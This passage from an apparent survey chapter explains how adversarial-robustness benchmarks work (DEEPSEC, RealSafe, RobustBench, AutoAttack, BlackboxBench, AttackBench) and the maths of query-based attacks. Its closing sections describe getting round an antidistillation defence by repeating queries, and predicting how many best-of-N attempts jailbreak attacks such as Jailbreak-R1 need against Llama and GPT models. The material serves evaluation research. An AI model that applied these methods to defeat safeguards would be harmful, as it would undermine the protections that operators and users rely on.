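DEEPSEC's developers replied in a GitHub discussion that Carlini (2019) had started. They argued that nobody can prove an adaptive attack is the best one, and suggested that adaptive attacks might be a separate research topic. They added that users could run the attacks on most defended models by swapping one model file for another. Carlini answered that security researchers had always considered adaptive attacks necessary for judging robustness, and that a GitHub thread wouldn't settle the disagreement.

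The first part of the reply is true but doesn't resolve the problem with the results. Any attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, and an attack on the defended model usually gives a much tighter limit than a replayed one. The second part concedes that the missing experiment was feasible. It would have meant running each existing attack once for every defence. The platform's code was last changed on 21 May 2019, according to Ecosyste.ms' *DEEPSEC*, an entry in a catalogue of open-source software.

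### RealSafe

Later the same year, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, published a grid that avoided the worst of these problems. They ran 15 attacks on 16 models, half trained on CIFAR-10 and half on ImageNet, using their own platform, which became known as RealSafe and later as ARES. For the defences, they used the original developers' code and trained models. Five attacks were white-box, four transfer-based, four score-based and two hard-label. If a defence hid or randomised its gradients, they replaced them with an approximation or an average, so the white-box attacks were partly adaptive.

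A selection from the results on CIFAR-10 shows how much a defence's standing depends on the attacker's access. Each figure is the accuracy left under an untargeted attack with ε = 8/255:

| Attack | Undefended | PGD training | TRADES | RSE | ADP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, white-box | 0.0% | 48.3% | 56.8% | 23.5% | 12.2% |
| BIM, transfer | 70.3% | 70.2% | 72.2% | 60.0% | 71.4% |
| NES, score-based | 0.0% | 65.5% | 66.7% | 79.7% | 12.1% |
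| NATTACK, score-based | 0.0% | 48.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% | 2.4% |

TRADES is a variant of adversarial training. RSE adds random noise inside the network and averages the predictions, and ADP combines several networks trained to disagree in useful ways. NES is the gradient estimation method that Ilyas and colleagues used in their query attacks.

In the transfer row, the undefended network does as well as the PGD-trained one, although a white-box attacker can fool it every time. This is partly because Dong and colleagues used the TRADES network as the surrogate for attacking all the others, since examples from ordinary networks seldom fooled the adversarially trained ones. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues later found in *RobustBench* that examples made on robust networks transfer poorly to networks without robust training. Using this one surrogate therefore made the undefended network look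 more robust than it was, and a reader who saw only this row would conclude that adversarial training was useless.

Against ADP, NATTACK, which uses only the model's output scores, left 2.4% accuracy, while the best white-box attack in the grid left 12.2%. The white-box attacks therefore overstated ADP's robust accuracy by at least 9.8 percentage points. A grid with several access levels can reveal failures like this that a purely white-box grid would hide.

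RSE resisted NES better than any other defence did. Dong and colleagues found that randomised defences also resisted other query attacks well, including hard-label ones, and that the two randomised defences on ImageNet usually beat the rest. Random noise in the scores can hide the small differences from which NES estimates a gradient. An attacker could send each image 25 times and average the scores, but this experiment's limit of 20,000 queries would then allow only 800 distinct images.

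NATTACK, however, gradually learns a distribution of changes that are likely to fool the model, instead of estimating a gradient. It cut RSE's accuracy to 48.6%, the same as for PGD training, so much of RSE's apparent strength against score-based attackers came from the weakness of NES and a similar method, SPSA. Dong and colleagues suggested that researchers look for query attacks that cope better with randomness.

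### Curves instead of points

Dong and colleagues also objected to reporting a single accuracy at a single ε, and drew two curves for each pair of attack and defence. One plots accuracy against ε. For an attack with a fixed limit, they used binary search to find the smallest ε that succeeded on each image. The other plots accuracy against the number of steps or queries, and can distinguish a defence whose accuracy falls to zero after 10 steps from one that takes 100.

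The ranking of defences changed along these curves. Under white-box attacks, for example, TRADES was more robust than PGD training at ε = 0.05 but less robust at ε = 0.15. Dong and colleagues concluded that a result at one setting can't show that one defence is more robust than another, and advised researchers to publish the whole curve.

This example is only a limited problem for ordinary comparisons, because both defences were trained for ε = 8/255, or about 0.03, and 0.15 is almost five times as large. At 8/255, TRADES was ahead under all 11 attacks in the published table. A reversal matters more within the range that an attacker might use, and a curve at least shows readers where it occurs.

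Dong and colleagues tested defences under threat models that the defences' developers had never claimed to handle, and they said so. They found, for example, that PGD training against changes limited per pixel also gave some protection against changes limited by Euclidean length. Carlini had criticised DEEPSEC because Ling and colleagues did the same without making clear which results fell outside a defence's claims.

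Croce and colleagues also criticised the RealSafe study for leaving out several of the best defences and attacks of the time and, in a few cases, for reporting a defence as more robust than its original developers had. The lowest accuracy for TRADES in the RealSafe table was 55.8%, and a stronger set of attacks later reduced what appears to be the same network to 53.08%.

### Averages and worst cases

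DEEPSEC ranked defences by their average accuracy over all attacks. On CIFAR-10 this put a simple form of adversarial training first, although earlier tests had shown that PGD training was more robust. The average also mixed threat models. Carlini explained that a score of 60% described an attacker who picks a way of measuring changes at random (the per-pixel limit 50% of the time, Euclidean length 45% and the number of pixels changed 5%), then picks an attack at random, and fails 60% of the time. A real attacker with several attacks would use the one that works instead of choosing at random.

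The RealSafe results show that an average can reverse a ranking even within one threat model. The table below compares RSE with Convex, a training method with a mathematical guarantee for small changes. The averages are calculated from the 11 untargeted attacks at ε = 8/255 that Dong and colleagues reported.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | RSE | Convex |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 4 white-box attacks | 28.4% | 34.7% |
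| Average of 4 transfer attacks | 60.5% | 56.5% |
| Average of 3 score-based attacks | 69.0% | 38.9% |
| Average of all 11 attacks | 51.1% | 43.8% |
| Strongest single attack | 23.5% | 32.9% |

RSE leads by 7 points on average but trails by 9 against the strongest attack. Nearly all of its average lead comes from NES and SPSA, the two attacks that random scores hinder most. Without them the lead is less than a point, so the average ranking depends on which attacks the evaluator included.

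Averaging is reasonable for damage from fog or camera noise, which nobody chooses in order to cause errors. A company might also average over attackers if it knew how common each kind was. But the number of attacks of each type in a grid mostly reflects what researchers have published, rather than how often anyone uses them.

A single faulty measurement can decide a worst-case score. For example, if a bug makes one attack exceed ε, the defence's score will be too low. The evaluator can guard against this by saving each successful adversarial example and rechecking its perturbation size and label.

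### AutoAttack

AutoAttack, a set of four attacks from 2020, measures the worst case for each image by running the attacks one after another, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed on. An example in the project's documentation, which Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* reproduces, uses 50 images and only two of the attacks. The network classified 46 images correctly before the attacks. The first attack fooled it on 19 of those and the second on one more, leaving 26 of the 50 images, a robust accuracy of 52%.

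Croce and colleagues describe the four attacks:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and maximises cross-entropy, the loss that classifiers normally use in training
- the same method with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR)
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label
- the Square Attack, the random-search method that needs only the model's scores

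None of these attacks needs tuning for a particular defence. This removes one source of error in earlier grids, where a badly chosen step size could make a model look robust.

The DLR loss deals with a simple form of gradient masking. A classifier turns its logits, or raw scores, into probabilities. If a developer multiplies all the logits by 100, every label stays the same, but the probability of the top label becomes so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. For a correctly classified image, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then zero. DLR avoids this by dividing one difference between logits by another:

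DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the logit for the correct label, max z_i is the largest logit for any other label, and z₁ and z₃ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. If the correct label has a logit of 4 and the next two labels have 3 and 1, DLR is −(4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or −1/3. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change the result, so the attack still has a usable gradient. DLR is positive when the model misclassifies the image.

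This fixes only one kind of masking, and FAB relies on gradients as well. The set includes the Square Attack because it doesn't use gradients. It changes square patches of the image at random and keeps a change if it moves the model's scores closer to a misclassification. Since it runs last, every image it fools is one that the three white-box attacks missed.

Croce and colleagues tested a defence whose developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. The Square Attack cut accuracy by more than 10 points beyond what the white-box attacks had achieved, bringing AutoAttack's result down to 18.50%. When they ran the Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. They then added an automatic warning that appears whenever the Square Attack brings robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the white-box result. The warning can miss a defence that resists both gradient-based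 attacks and random search.

### RobustBench and its entry rules

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues built around AutoAttack. In effect, it compares many defences against one very strong attack. The attacker always has white-box access, and each table fixes the dataset and the perturbation limit ε, which is chosen so that the perturbation shouldn't alter an image's true label. Croce and colleagues run the evaluation themselves. Developers must publish a paper and supply the trained model, although they don't have to make the model public. They can submit AutoAttack results before supplying the model, but the leaderboard marks those results as unverified.

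Because one fixed set of attacks can't suit every defence, RobustBench limits which defences may enter. Its three rules exclude:

- classifiers whose gradient with respect to the image is generally zero, such as those that round pixel values
- classifiers with any randomness in their predictions
- classifiers that solve an optimisation problem each time they process an image, which makes gradients very expensive or difficult to compute

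Croce and colleagues argue that these kinds of defences usually hinder standard attacks without making the model much more robust. Testing them properly requires an attack designed by hand, and nobody has found a standard method that works for them all. The researchers chose to report reliable results for fewer defences rather than include more defences whose robustness might be greatly overestimated. They promised to relax the rules if better tests appeared.

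RobustBench excludes randomised defences, including some useful ones. Randomised smoothing is excluded even though it has a mathematical proof of robustness, as are RSE and the two randomised ImageNet defences that did well against query attacks in the RealSafe study. Someone whose attackers can only send queries might reasonably want one of these defences, but RobustBench offers no way to compare it with the alternatives. A high position on the leaderboard means that a model is robust to white-box attackers compared with other models that a standard test can handle.

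Anyone can also submit a stronger attack on a model listed on the leaderboard, which has one column for AutoAttack's result and another for the lowest accuracy anyone has found. For MixedNUTS, which combines two networks, the listed 69.71% comes from its developers' evaluation, according to a copy of the leaderboard in Carlini's *Initial Query*. On its website, RobustBench calls adaptive tests and AutoAttack complementary and says it wants the best known figure for each model.

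This combination avoids a problem with an earlier site, RobustML, which collected developers' claims and relied entirely on volunteers to test them. Croce and colleagues observed that volunteers did so too rarely for the site to give a current picture. With AutoAttack as a minimum, every verified entry has at least one serious test. But outside tests remain voluntary, so a famous defence may have faced many adaptive attacks and an obscure one none, and the column for the best known result does not show this difference. Researchers fill part of that gap with studies that break published defences one by one, using an attack designed for each.

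### The leaderboard since 2025

The copy of the documentation that Ecosyste.ms stored in August 2025 lists these leading models:

| Dataset and limit | Best robust accuracy | Same model without attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% |

An ordinary network scores 0% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet under the same attacks. The best model from a 2019 paper scores 59.53% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, so the top score rose by about 14 points in five years. Even the leading model classifies a fifth of the test images correctly when they are unaltered but incorrectly after an attacker makes changes that most people wouldn't notice.

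The project has since become inactive. Ecosyste.ms dates the last change to the RobustBench library to 31 March 2025. In February 2026, another software index, SourcePulse, still listed the last change as 11 months earlier in its entry *robustbench by RobustBench* and rated the project's responsiveness as inactive. The leading entries on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet come from papers from 2023 and 2024, so the tables are a poor guide to newer work.

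The gap between the top two entries on ImageNet is too small to justify preferring one training method to another. First place scores 59.68% and second place 59.56%, a difference of six images if the test set has 5,000, as in the documentation's example. The documentation also warns that ImageNet scores can shift slightly with the software version.

Bigger gaps can also mislead, because the leaderboard ranks finished models whose developers used networks of very different sizes. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, a training method from 2021, appears in the CIFAR-10 table with three networks. Its robust accuracy is 66.10% with the largest, 63.38% with the middle one and 58.50% with the smallest. Network size alone therefore makes a difference of more than 7 points, as large as the gap between many rival methods. Extra training images also improve robust accuracy. RobustBench lists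 the network and any extra data beside each entry, so readers can compare similar models, but it doesn't adjust the ranking for these differences. The library also distributes trained models without their training code, so developers can't use it directly to try one method on another's network.

The collection of models has been useful for testing attacks. Researchers used to test each new attack on two well-known defences, and by 2021 the results were so close that the best two attacks on one defence differed by 0.03 points. Croce and colleagues warned that some attacks might be overfitted to those two models and recommended testing on many. AttackBench, a later platform, ranks the attacks themselves.

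A good score also applies only to the kind of change tested. In an experiment in the documentation, the ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks correctly classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog changes pixels by much more than 8/255, and these three networks had never trained on it. Adversarial training still helps on average across many kinds of image damage.

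## Experiments that limit queries and computation

RobustBench ranks models by how often a strong attack succeeds, regardless of how many queries or how much computation the attack uses. But an attacker may have to pay for every query, and an evaluator may have 30 models to test on one graphics card. Some experiments therefore set a *query budget*, the largest number of calls to the target that an attack may make per example or goal. Others similarly limit computation.

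### Estimating a gradient from scores

A score-based attack can send its noisy copies of a picture in pairs. Let f(x) be the score that a classifier gives to "gibbon" for the picture x, and let u be a pattern of random noise with one entry for each pixel value. One copy has a faint version of the pattern added and the other has it subtracted. If the first copy gets the higher score, moving in the direction of the pattern helps. With n patterns, the estimate is

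g = (1/2nσ) Σ [f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

where σ controls how faint the noise is. For small σ, the difference in square brackets is about 2σ times the slope of f in the direction uᵢ. Dividing by 2σ leaves the slope, so each pattern counts in proportion to how much it helps. If the entries of each pattern are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the average over many patterns approaches the true gradient.

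Sending copies in pairs cancels out f(x). With single copies, this large constant would multiply every random pattern and obscure the small differences that the attacker wants to measure.

Each pattern requires two queries, so a step with n = 50 patterns requires 100. A limit of 10,000 queries therefore allows 100 steps, or 99 if the attacker uses one more query per step to check whether the picture has fooled the model. A white-box attacker gets an exact gradient from one forward and backward pass.

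The estimate is also crude. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, and 50 random patterns capture on average 50/150,528 of the gradient's squared length, or 0.03%. The attack still makes progress because the small correct part adds up over many steps, while the errors mostly cancel. Using 500 patterns would align the estimate about three times better with the true gradient, but the budget would run out after 10 steps. Searching fewer directions helps more. If an attacker knew 1,000 directions that together contained the gradient, which is roughly what Liu and colleagues try to find with a reference model, 50 patterns would capture about 5% of its squared length.

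### Searching without a gradient

Random search, as in the Square Attack, needs only one query per trial, so a budget of 10,000 queries allows nearly 10,000 trials. The attack discards information about how much each change helped, but it can update its perturbation after one successful trial instead of first combining 50 weak measurements.

Hard-label attacks work at the *decision boundary*, where the model's label changes. The attacker starts from a picture with the wrong label and searches the line between it and the original for the point where the label switches. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries locate that point to within 1/1,024 of the line's length. Roughly half of all noisy copies of the picture at that point fall on each side of the boundary, so every label is informative, and the attacker can average the noise patterns to estimate which way the boundary faces. The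 attacker then moves along the boundary towards the original and repeats the search.

Score-based and hard-label attacks also fail in different ways. A score-based attack usually stays within ε of the original image from the start, and fails if it runs out of queries before the label changes. A hard-label attack starts with a misclassified image, and fails if it can't bring that image within ε of the original before the queries run out. To compare them, an evaluator has to fix both ε and the number of queries, and count a hard-label run as a success only if its final image is within ε.

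### BlackboxBench

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Sixteen of the query attacks use scores and 13 use only labels. The study ran 14,950 evaluations, counting each attack on each target under each setting as one. Query attacks account for 1,618 of these and transfer attacks for 13,332, because each transfer attack has to run on many pairs of surrogate and target models.

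All the query attacks follow the same four stages: choose a starting picture, query the target, generate a change, and decide whether to keep it. Score-based and hard-label attacks have separate code for these stages, but within each group a researcher can replace one stage without changing the others. For transfer attacks, the code instead transforms the picture, computes the surrogate's gradient, chooses a direction and takes a step. Because the stages fit together, Zheng and colleagues could also combine transfer attacks. They tried 98 pairs, and the best fooled its targets on 78.5% of images on average.

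Shared code removes accidental differences between attacks, but, as in DEEPSEC, a reimplemented attack may be weaker than the original. Zheng and colleagues also ran most attacks with two measures of perturbation size, although some were designed for only one. A poor result may therefore come from adapting the attack to the other measure.

The most efficient query attacks all used surrogate models. On ResNet-50, an ordinary ImageNet classifier, MCG was the best score-based attack, with PRGF close behind, and CISA was the best hard-label attack. Among score-based attacks without surrogates, the Square Attack was the best random search and SignHunter the best gradient estimator. Ranking MCG above the Square Attack compares attackers with different access, a mistake that Suya and colleagues exposed by giving the Square Attack surrogates too. The ranking shows that surrogates help, but not whether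 MCG uses them better than a simple combination of surrogates and the Square Attack would.

The size of ε also affected how much the attacks differed. At ε = 1/255, the best score-based attacks, MCG and the Square Attack, each succeeded on 31% of images. At 32/255, NES succeeded on 79% and every other score-based attack on 100%, so a test at that setting is almost useless for identifying the best attack.

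The number of queries needed varied greatly from image to image. On some images, every attack failed or needed a very large number of queries, and plots of ResNet-50's decision boundary suggest that these images lie far from it. But the attacks' average results hardly changed when Zheng and colleagues drew five random sets of 1,000 images, each with one image per class.

### Why the average query count misleads

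Like many researchers, Zheng and colleagues report each attack's average number of queries over only the images on which it succeeded. This can make a worse attack appear to need fewer queries than a better one.

Take two invented attacks on 1,000 images, with a budget of 10,000 queries each. Attack A fools the model on 400 images, after 500 queries on average. Attack B fools it on the same 400 images, each time with fewer queries than A and after 400 on average. It also succeeds on 500 harder images, at an average of 4,000 queries. B is better for the attacker on every image where either succeeds, yet its average is almost five times as high:

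| Invented results | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 40% | 90% |
| Average queries, successes only | 500 | 2,400 |
| Average queries, all images | 6,200 | 3,160 |
| Total queries per success | 15,500 | 3,511 |

B's average is higher because it includes the hard images that B solved, while A's average leaves out the images A failed to solve. The last two rows include the 10,000 queries that an attack uses on each image it fails to solve. They rank the attacks correctly here, but their values depend on the query budget. If the budget had been 20,000 queries and neither attack had solved any more images, A's average over all images would have risen to 12,200.

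A plot of success rate against budget avoids both problems. It includes every image, and readers can look up the success rate for whichever budget applies. B's curve would never fall below A's, since B is always faster on the images that A solves. One long run usually gives the whole curve, but a separate run is needed for each budget if the attack's search depends on the total budget, for example if it makes smaller changes as the budget runs out.

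Zheng and colleagues drew such curves for the score-based attacks on ResNet-50. Nearly all the attacks eventually reached a high success rate, so the final rates alone would barely distinguish them. The curves for the four leading surrogate-based attacks rose fastest. AdvFlow's curve was almost vertical because it needed many queries on every image before it succeeded on any. It would therefore rank near the bottom under a low query limit but perform much like the rest under a high one.

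For hard-label attacks, they instead plotted the size of the change, measured as mean squared error over all pixel values, against the number of queries. CISA's changes shrank fastest at first. The plot is useful for tracking progress, but it doesn't give the success rate under a per-pixel limit, because a change with a small mean squared error can still alter a few pixels by more than ε.

### Query costs across models and defences

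To compare network architectures, Zheng and colleagues divided the average query count by the success rate and took a higher result to mean that a model is harder to attack. By this measure, two newer designs, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, were usually harder to attack with queries than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Plots of the decision boundaries around three images were smoother and less fragmented for the newer networks, which may explain the difference.

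The ratio has the same fault as the average. Suppose the figures in the table came from one attack on two models. The model fooled on 40% of images would have a ratio of 500/0.4, or 1,250, and the model fooled on 90% would have a ratio of 2,400/0.9, or about 2,667. The second model would rank as harder to attack, even though the attack fools it more often. Zheng and colleagues report that attacks on the newer networks generally needed more queries and succeeded less often, and where that is true the ranking stands. The ranking only compares how many queries attacks need. In a separate test of 12 networks from four families, including ConvNeXt and ViT, none could withstand a white-box attack.

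They also tested defences against targeted attacks on ImageNet. Adversarial training greatly reduced the success rate, while the average number of queries stayed close to that for the undefended model. With RND, which adds random noise to each query, attacks needed more queries but succeeded almost as often. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the two defences offer different kinds of resistance. However, the average for adversarial training stayed steady partly because it excludes failed attacks, which were much more common than on the undefended model and used up their query budgets. If failed attacks were included, both defences would increase the number of queries an attacker uses.

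A third defence, AAA, changes the scores that the model returns so that score-based attacks move in the wrong direction. It sharply cut their success rates without retraining, but it does nothing against hard-label attacks, which the same attacker could use instead. Two hard-label attacks, SFA and RayS, succeeded on more than 70% of images against every defence that Zheng and colleagues tested. Three others succeeded on about 40%, and OPT and Sign-OPT often failed on every image, so a defence tested only with OPT would have looked almost perfect.

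### Counting the cost of white-box attacks

White-box attackers can run the model themselves, so their main constraint is computation. Giving each attack the same number of steps doesn't equalise computation, because one step may take a single forward and backward pass or several. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that some attacks also restart many times or search for good settings as they run, which gives them an advantage if nobody counts the extra computation.

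In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) placed each model inside a wrapper that records every forward and backward pass and stops the attack after 2,000 in total, enough for 1,000 ordinary steps. The wrapper keeps the best adversarial example found, whereas many attack programs return the last one even if an earlier one was better. They used it to test 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and from the attacks' original developers.

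Their score measures how close an attack comes to the best known solution. For each image, they take the smallest successful change that any attack in the collection has found. These smallest changes give a curve of accuracy against ε, and each single attack has its own curve, which can't lie below it. If A is the area under the attack's curve and A\* the area under the best known one, the score is

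(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A\*)

where ρ is the model's accuracy without an attack and ε₀ is the size of change at which the best known curve reaches zero. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and ε₀ is 10, measured in steps of 1/255. The rectangle ρε₀ has an area of 9. If A\* is 3 and A is 3.6, the attack scores 5.4/6, or 90%. An attack that always finds the smallest known change scores 100%, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores zero. The final ranking averages the scores over several models.

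The best known solution may still be far from the best possible one. Every attack in AttackBench uses gradients, so a defence that masks gradients could make them all less effective. An attack might then score close to 100% while missing much smaller changes to the input that would also succeed. Adding a stronger attack to the collection would lower the scores of the others.

A few attacks did consistently well, but none reached 100% over all models, which suggests that combining attacks would give better results. Versions of the same attack often differed more than different attacks did. When Cinà and colleagues limited the sum of all pixel changes on CIFAR-10, the original version of APGD, the self-adjusting form of PGD used in AutoAttack, scored 90.9%, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox scored 26%. The Toolbox version restarts five times by default instead of once,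 so it used up its passes before it could try smaller values of ε. On ImageNet, with a per-pixel limit, the original version scored only 39.1%, while another library's version, which uses the DLR loss by default instead of cross-entropy, scored 97.0%.

Many evaluators use the default settings, so these results are a fair reason to be cautious with the software. They are less informative about the attacks themselves, since changing one setting might remove most of the gap.

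Cinà and colleagues also recorded running times. These are three of the leading attacks on ImageNet with a limit on the sum of all changes:

| Attack | Score | Passes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | 98.0% | 1,366 | 1,086 s |
| PDPGD | 97.3% | 1,998 | 339 s |
| EAD | 90.7% | 609 | 78 s |

APGD used about a third fewer passes than PDPGD but took three times as long, partly because it was designed for a fixed ε and has to search for the smallest ε that works. APGD is slightly better when passes are limited, but an evaluator with limited time might choose PDPGD, or run EAD first and spend the remaining time on the images where EAD fails.

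### Dividing a budget among several attacks

If several attacks together do better than any one alone, the evaluator has to decide how to divide the budget among them. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an optimisation problem. Its collection contains white-box attacks that look for the smallest successful change, restarts of those attacks, and versions aimed at particular wrong labels. Each run may use up to 1,000 passes, which the paper calls queries, and the total must not exceed a chosen budget.

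A greedy method starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds passes wherever they raise the average AttackBench score most per pass. If 100 passes for one attack would add 0.5 points and 400 passes for another would add 1.6, it chooses the first, which gains 0.005 points per pass rather than 0.004. It stops when the budget runs out or no addition raises the score.

With a per-pixel limit and 4,000 passes, the method gives 800 passes to the FMN attack, 800 to APGD with cross-entropy loss, and 2,400 to APGD with the DLR loss, mostly for restarts. With a limit on the sum of changes, FMN's main run gets only 100 passes, because longer runs seldom improved on what the other attacks had found.

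Scionis and colleagues chose the shares using 17 models and tested them on 13 others. The average scores on the two groups differed by less than 0.4 points, so the method had not simply fitted the first group. Over the whole curve of accuracy against ε, the 12,000-pass combination did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 new models for the sum of changes, on 12 for Euclidean length and on 10 for the per-pixel limit.

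At the standard values of ε, for which AutoAttack is normally used, the result was more mixed:

| Limit on the change | Models where 12,000 passes did at least as well as AutoAttack | Average difference in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of changes | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| Euclidean length | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| Per-pixel limit | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The comparison doesn't equalise computation, because AutoAttack stops working on an image as soon as it succeeds. With the per-pixel limit, AutoAttack used between 192 and 6,691 passes per image, depending on the model, so the 12,000-pass combination used more and still did slightly worse. The combination's advantage is more convincing when the limit is on Euclidean length. On one CIFAR-10 model, AutoAttack left 70.9% accuracy after 6,983 passes per image, while the combination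 left 70.2% after 4,000. The difference is only seven images in 1,000, but the combination used little more than half as many passes.

An evaluator who wants the whole curve has a stronger reason to use the combination, because it produces the curve in one run. AutoAttack requires a separate run for each ε, and Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten values to draw their curve.

They also suggest a way to save computation when testing a new defence. More passes can only lower a defence's measured accuracy, so if the new defence's curve after 4,000 passes is below an older defence's curve after 12,000, the evaluator can reject it and skip the other 8,000. The new defence would also finish below the older one in the full test, but this doesn't prove that the older defence is better, since an attack outside the collection might lower its curve further. The collection has no black-box attacks, so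 a defence that masks its gradients could rank higher than it should.

### A defence that depends on the query budget

Whether some defences appear to work depends on the budget chosen. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model (the student) on the answers of a stronger one (the teacher). Companies that sell access to a teacher often forbid this, and some researchers have tried to make the teacher's answers less useful for training. One such defence, antidistillation sampling, shifts the teacher's choice of words towards those likely to worsen the student's performance. In the original test, a setting that reduced the teacher's accuracy by about 20% reduced the student's by about 40%.

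The attacker in that test asked each question once. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) shows that this merges the limit on how many different questions the attacker has with the limit on how many queries it can make. Good questions are expensive to write, but repeating one takes only another query. Libon and colleagues kept the original 5,231 school mathematics questions and raised the number of queries in stages from 5,231 to 20,924. Their attacker used the extra queries to repeat questions the teacher had got wrong, up to two more times each.

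The student's accuracy rose with the query budget. At the three weakest settings of the defence, using twice as many queries as questions brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with ordinary answers from the teacher. Only the attacker's budget had changed, so at these settings the defence would appear to offer some protection in a test with 5,231 queries but almost none in a test with 10,462.

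Libon and colleagues contrast the original 40% loss with a loss of only a few per cent, but extra queries explain only part of the difference. The original attacker trained the student on the teacher's raw answers, many of which contain long stretches of repeated nonsense caused by the defence. Libon and colleagues deleted these stretches before training, which recovered much of the lost accuracy even without extra queries. Their attacker also needs to know which answers are wrong. The benchmark supplies the correct answers, but someone copying a model's skill on new questions might not have them.

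Libon and colleagues propose giving the attacker as many queries as an honest user would need to get correct answers from the weakened teacher. A stronger defence makes the teacher less accurate, so the attacker gets more queries. With this budget, the student recovered almost completely even at the stronger of the defence settings that left the teacher with at least 70% accuracy, although they interpolated this result from the budgets they had tested.

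They acknowledge that their estimate of the honest user's needs is too low, because it averages only over questions the teacher answered correctly within 16 tries. These made up more than 90% of the questions in the main settings but only 67% at one much stronger setting, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

The attacker's level of access mattered as well as its budget. Some services let users supply the beginning of the model's answer. When Libon and colleagues gave the attacker this ability, the student gained about 5 percentage points at every budget.

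### Estimating how many attempts an attack needs

Repeated attempts also help attackers who want a language model to answer harmful requests. An attack that works one time in ten reaches 65% in ten tries only if every request is equally hard. If it instead works one time in five on half the requests and never on the others, the average success rate for a single try is still 10%, but after ten tries it is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 45%, and it can never pass 50%. An evaluator therefore needs to know how difficulty varies across requests to predict success at large budgets.

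Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. They make n attempts at each request, fit the distribution to the number of successes, and predict the success rate after a larger number of attempts, N:

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) · (n/N)^α

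The parameter α comes from the fitted distribution and describes how many requests have a success probability close to zero. With a small α there are many such requests, and the success rate rises slowly. Turning the formula round gives the number of attempts needed for a target rate τ:

N ≈ n · [(1 − ASR(n)) / (1 − τ)]^(1/α)

If an attack succeeds on 90% of requests after 200 attempts and α is 0.5, reaching 95% will take 200 × 2², or 800 attempts. If α is 1, it will take 400.

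Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests with three attacks, two target models and two judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which uses each request's observed success rate as its true probability, had an average error of 12.04 points. Its predictions are usually too low because a request with no successes in 100 attempts is given no chance of succeeding later.

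They also predicted how many attempts would be needed for a 95% success rate, this time from 200 attempts per request:

| Attack | Target model | Measured | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes to letters | Llama-3.1-8B | 484 | 466 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Llama-3.1-8B | 320 | 382 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | GPT-4.1-mini | 223 | 197 |

The errors are between 4% and 19%. This test is easier than it looks, because the three predictions extend to at most 2.5 times the attempts already made, and the last goes barely beyond them. The predictions for 1,000 attempts, made from only 100, are better evidence for the method.

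Here too, the ranking of attacks depended on the number of attempts allowed. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to letters did worse on the first attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write attacks, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had a success rate of 92.6% and ADV-LLM 75.2%, according to one judge.

The formula uses a beta distribution, which gives every request some chance of success, so the predicted rate always approaches 100%. If a model never answers certain requests, the true rate levels off below that, and a prediction far beyond the measured range will be too high.

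Judging errors also build up over many attempts. If a judge mislabels 1 in 1,000 harmless answers as harmful, and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of recording at least one false success across 1,000 harmless answers. Feng and colleagues treat the judge's randomness as part of each attempt, so their method predicts the judge's verdicts, including the mistaken ones. Estimating real harm from such figures would require people to check the answers judged successful.

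### Costs that a query count leaves out

Two attacks with the same number of queries can take very different amounts of time, even if both do the same small amount of computation between queries. An attacker who estimates a gradient with 50 pairs of images can send all 100 images at once. An attacker who uses random search has to wait for each answer before choosing the next change. If the service takes half a second to reply and accepts 100 queries at a time, 10,000 queries take the first attacker 50 seconds and the second about 83 minutes. Limiting queries per minute would remove most of that difference.

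Queries also differ in how much computation they require. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, although AttackBench counts them equally. A query to a language model may contain ten words or a hundred thousand, and most services charge by length. In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, changing letters at random takes almost no computation, while Jailbreak-R1 runs a reasoning model to write each attempt. Libon and colleagues don't count anything the attacker does on their own computers, since the company selling access can't control it. This is sensible for a company deciding how many queries to allow, but it can't show whether distillation would be worth the attacker's money.

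Repeated queries may also get an attacker caught. Some defences check for long runs of similar queries, and a company can close the account. Later queries may therefore be much riskier than earlier ones, although they all count equally towards a query budget.

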